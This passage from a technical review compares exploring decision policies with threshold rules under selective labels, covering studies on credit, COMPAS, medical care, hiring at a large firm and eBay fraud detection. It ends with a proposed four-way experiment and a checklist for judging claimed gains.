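Rateike and colleagues tested whether data on refused applicants could make an exploring policy steadier. They used COMPAS, a German credit dataset with 1,000 people, and a medical dataset with 17,570, in which the decision was whether to offer extra care. The cost was 0.5 for the first two and 0.1 for the third. Learning began with a strict policy that accepted 10–18% of cases and ran for 200 rounds of 64 cases, with ten random starts.

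The baselines for the autoencoder were neural networks trained on accepted cases, with inverse propensity weights. The table gives effective utility per 100 cases and the acceptance gap in percentage points, both averaged over the learning period.

| Dataset | Measure | Network, no fairness penalty | Network with fairness penalty | Autoencoder with unlabelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Effective utility | 4.6 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
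| COMPAS | Acceptance gap | 14.6 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| Credit | Effective utility | 20.4 | 19.4 | 20.3 |
| Credit | Acceptance gap | 10.8 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| Medical | Effective utility | 7.6 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Medical | Acceptance gap | 19.1 | 11.0 | 10.1 |

The autoencoder earned more than the network with the fairness penalty on all three datasets and also had smaller gaps. Starting from a lenient policy that accepted nearly half of the cases changed each of these utilities by less than one point. In the credit-score simulation, by contrast, a bank's starting threshold determined whether it learned anything. Every method here explored, so it could recover from a strict start.

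The evidence on stability is weaker. The next table shows average test utility per 100 cases over rounds 125 to 200, with its temporal variance in brackets. The last column is for a version of the autoencoder that learned from unlabelled cases before the first decision but ignored refused applicants afterwards.

| Dataset | Network with fairness penalty | Autoencoder with unlabelled cases | Autoencoder that ignores refused applicants |
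|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4.3 (0.5) | 8.6 (0.4) | 4.2 (0.3) |
| Credit | 17.1 (1.3) | 18.8 (1.0) | 14.9 (0.5) |
| Medical | 6.4 (0.5) | 7.9 (0.2) | 5.9 (0.3) |

The version that ignored refused applicants was the steadiest on two of the three datasets but earned the least on all three. A policy can be stable because it has settled on poor decisions, so temporal variance means little without the average. On COMPAS, the full method's temporal variance was 0.1 lower, but it varied by 0.3 to 0.4 between random starts. The clear gain on that dataset was in the amount earned, which doubled.

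The credit results also come from a test set of only 150 people, so the measured utility of a single policy has a standard error of about 3 points per 100 cases. Comparing two policies on the same people removes some of this noise, but a lead of 1.7 points is still weak evidence that one policy is better.

Rateike and colleagues present the two networks as the method of Kilbertus and colleagues, with and without its fairness penalty. But the networks minimised a log loss in which the cost c weighted each kind of error, whereas the earlier method followed the gradient of utility. The table therefore shows the instability of a related method, and the original may be more or less stable. The study also did not include a threshold rule in its comparison, so it shows that unlabelled cases can help an exploring policy but does not show that exploring does better than predicting.

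In one of their simulations, universities admitted students whose hidden potential did not depend on gender but whose recorded grades did. The fair policy earned less than the unfair one when utility was measured by grades. When it was measured by potential, the two earned about the same, and the fair policy had a much smaller acceptance gap. This result is partly built into the simulation, and nobody can observe potential directly. Still, a measured loss of utility may only reflect bias in the records used to measure it.

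### Two changes at once

The 2020 comparison changed the training objective and the data together, so either change could explain why the exploring policies did better. The three-band lender shows why this matters. The table below gives the lender's utility when it keeps a separate repayment rate for each band and when it has to choose between the two imperfect predictors described earlier. Predictor 1 is more accurate, but Predictor 2 leads to better decisions. The utilities assume that the data include plenty of loans to every band they cover, and that the lender refuses any band without a record.

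| Data from | Training objective | Separate rate for each band | Choice of Predictor 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that accepts only band A | Likelihood | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Threshold that accepts only band A | Utility | 0.125 | 0.125 or 0.137 |
| Exploring policy | Likelihood | 0.137 | 0.125 |
| Exploring policy | Utility | 0.137 | 0.137 |

An experiment like the 2020 one would compare only the top and bottom rows, and would find a gain of 0.012 for both lenders. But the lender with separate rates gets the whole gain from better data and could keep its predictor. The lender with two poor predictors gains nothing from better data alone, because Predictor 1 still has the higher likelihood. Training for utility on the old data leaves its two predictors tied, since both accept band A, the only band in the records. This lender needs both changes, or a better model.

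A test that separates the two effects could go as follows:

1. Take a dataset with an outcome for everybody, and hide the outcomes.
2. Build a threshold rule and an exploring policy from the same starting model. Apply both to the same cases, reveal the outcomes of those they accept, and record the propensities.
3. Train the same class of model on each set of labels twice, once for likelihood and once for utility.
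4. Turn all four results into rules of the same form, which accept everybody above a cut-off. Otherwise the random refusals of a logistic policy count against it in the final comparison.
5. Compare their utility on held-out cases, and repeat everything with many random starts.

The exploring policy will usually collect more labels, because it accepts some extra people. In the lender's example, it made 6,000 loans per 10,000 applicants, compared with 5,000 for the threshold rule. Repeating the test with a random 5,000 of the 6,000 would show whether the variety of the labels matters or just their number. If the test runs over many rounds, the two collectors should keep gathering data independently of the four learners. If a learner gathered its own data, changing its objective would also change the data.

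Kilbertus and colleagues ran the top and bottom rows. Rateike and colleagues ran something close to the third, but with a different cost, a different model and 64 cases a round instead of 4,096, so their figures can't be combined with those from the earlier experiment. For the second row, the 2020 paper gives a theorem about what can go wrong but no experiment. The studies of training objectives described above compared likelihood with utility on the same data, mostly for problems with many actions. None of them ran all four rows.

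### Exploration in hiring

A firm learns whether an applicant is good enough to hire only by interviewing them, so interview decisions have selective labels. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) uses 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of the applicants without an interview and hired only about one in ten of those they interviewed.

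Li and colleagues trained two screening algorithms on the 2,617 interviews from 2016 and 2017. Both predicted, by the same penalised logistic regression, whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. The supervised algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predictions. The exploring one used a method called an upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted probability + 1.96 · √( (x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄) )

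The square root measures how much an applicant's record x differs from the training data, where x̄ is the average record and V summarises how much the records vary. If two applicants have the same prediction, the algorithm chooses the more unusual one. This choice is not random, so the algorithm is not an exploring policy in the sense of Kilbertus and colleagues, and the firm could not use inverse propensity weights on the labels it collected.

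The researchers then ran both algorithms on the 39,947 applications from January 2018 to April 2019. Each algorithm chose as many people as the recruiters had interviewed and retrained after every 100 applicants.

| | Recruiters | Supervised algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that lead to a hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic share of interviews | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
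| Women's share of interviews | 34% | 41% | 38% |

Both algorithms did far better than the recruiters, who made roughly 230 hires from 2,275 interviews. At these rates, the same number of hires would have taken about 710 interviews with the supervised algorithm and 840 with the exploring one. The algorithms differed much more in whom they chose. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. Their share of the people chosen for interview was about a third of that with the supervised algorithm and nearly twice that with the exploring one, which had no diversity target. The exploring algorithm still raised their share when Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from its inputs.

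The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because nobody interviewed most of the people they chose. Li and colleagues weighted the outcomes of similar people who were interviewed, using a model fitted to the recruiters' choices. Their formula includes the correction for the share of people selected, which the 2020 paper leaves out. The correction equals 1 here because each method selects the same number of people.

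Weighting fails if recruiters acted on information missing from the data, but they never met the applicants and saw only a standardised form. The firm also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the applicants picked by strict recruiters were hired no more often than those picked by lenient ones. If recruiters had spotted talent not recorded in the data, the strict recruiters' picks should have been hired more often.

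It is less clear than the table suggests that exploring lowered the hiring rate. Li and colleagues also took each algorithm's top quarter of the people who had been interviewed, and compared those whom only one algorithm chose. The firm hired 14% of those chosen only by the exploring algorithm and 10% of those chosen only by the supervised one. For the top half the figures were 11% and 8%, and for the top three quarters they were equal. This comparison needs no weights, but it leaves out everyone the recruiters did not interview, who are the people exploration is meant for.

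The exploring algorithm also could not learn from choosing applicants whom the recruiters had rejected, because there was no outcome to observe. Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that would choose 50 theatre majors for interview when the recruiters had interviewed only five. Its estimates for theatre majors would stay uncertain for longer than in live use, so it would keep choosing them for longer. A live version might have made up sooner for the weaker choices it made while exploring. In a simulated extension reported in the working paper, Li and colleagues found that exploring algorithms learned more effectively when applicants' chances of being hired changed over time.

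This study compares the first and third rows of the four-row table, since both algorithms were trained for prediction. Exploration greatly changed which applicants got a chance. The evidence is mixed on whether it produced better hires than supervised screening within 16 months. The outcome measured is the firm's own hiring decision, which may be biased.

### From past records to live decisions

Like the hiring study, *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used only past records, in this case to test a policy for payment fraud at eBay. A transaction that eBay's system blocks never gets a fraud label. The researchers used REINFORCE, as Kilbertus and colleagues did, and trained a policy on 2.06 million approved transactions and 3.91 million blocked ones to pass or block payments.

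A language model wrote the reward function. In each of 40 rounds, it proposed ten versions in code, the researchers trained a policy on each, and the results went into the next prompt. For blocked transactions, the winning version rewarded the policy for blocking when the newest risk model gave a high score and for passing when it gave a low one. This is a form of reject inference that uses the risk model's score in place of the missing label.

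Qu and colleagues trained on data from February 2026, chose the best reward using data from March, and tested on data from April to July. They compared the systems on precision, the share of blocked money that was fraudulent, with each system set to catch the same share of all fraudulent money.

| Share of fraudulent money caught | Old production score | Policy trained on approved payments | Policy trained on approved and blocked payments |
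|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47.1% | 50.4% | 55.2% |
| 85% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 29.9% | 33.0% | 35.9% |

Keeping the test months out of both training and selection is good practice, and several test months are necessary because results vary widely between them. At 80% caught, the old score's precision was 61% in April and 19% in May. The policy trained on both kinds of payment beat the one trained only on approved payments in 7 of 12 month-by-month comparisons, a less decisive result than in the pooled table.

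The test cannot show whether the policy makes the right decisions on the payments it was built to handle. Blocked payments have no fraud labels, so precision can be measured only on payments that the old system approved. The policy's gain over the old score may also come partly from its newer risk-score inputs, or from its ability to block a payment at two checkpoints instead of one.

Yang and colleagues also tested their exploration floor on synthetic and existing data. None of these three studies compared an exploring policy with a threshold rule on live applicants. The live experiments at Criteo and in Sierra Leone tested other ways of improving decisions, not the value of exploration.

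A lender could run such a trial by assigning applicants at random to one of two rules. Suppose one rule accepts band A and the other accepts A and B. The true difference in profit is 0.012 per applicant, and the trial would need about 7,400 applicants before that difference reached two standard errors. Most of them would provide no information about the difference, because the two rules treat bands A and C identically. If the lender examines only band B, where the rules disagree, it needs only the 480 or so loans calculated earlier, which it could make from 1,600 applicants. It needs no control group to measure profit, because a refusal earns exactly zero.

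Testing exploration takes longer than testing the final rule it produces, because in the first round exploration only costs the lender money. A short trial would therefore find that it loses money. The two arms also have to keep separate loan records. If both rules retrain on all the loans, the threshold rule learns about band B from the other arm's experiments, and the measured gain shrinks.

### A checklist for a claimed gain

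- Find out whose outcomes the test used. If they come only from people whom the old system accepted, the gain says nothing about the others.
- Check that profit is per applicant, unless every method accepts the same number.
- Give the predictor the exploring data too. If it then matches the policy, the lender needs better data and can keep its model.
- Compare the inputs, model classes and amount of tuning. A policy with newer features or hundreds of attempts behind it should win against an old score with neither.
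- Ask how many new cases it took before effective utility overtook the old rule, and convert that number into months at the organisation's own volume.
- Look at every random start, including the worst. An organisation will deploy one of them, not the median.
- Compute the standard error of the difference on the cases where the rules disagree.
- Repeat the comparison at other plausible costs.
- Check what the recorded outcome stands for. A hire is a manager's decision, and a rearrest depends partly on where the police look.
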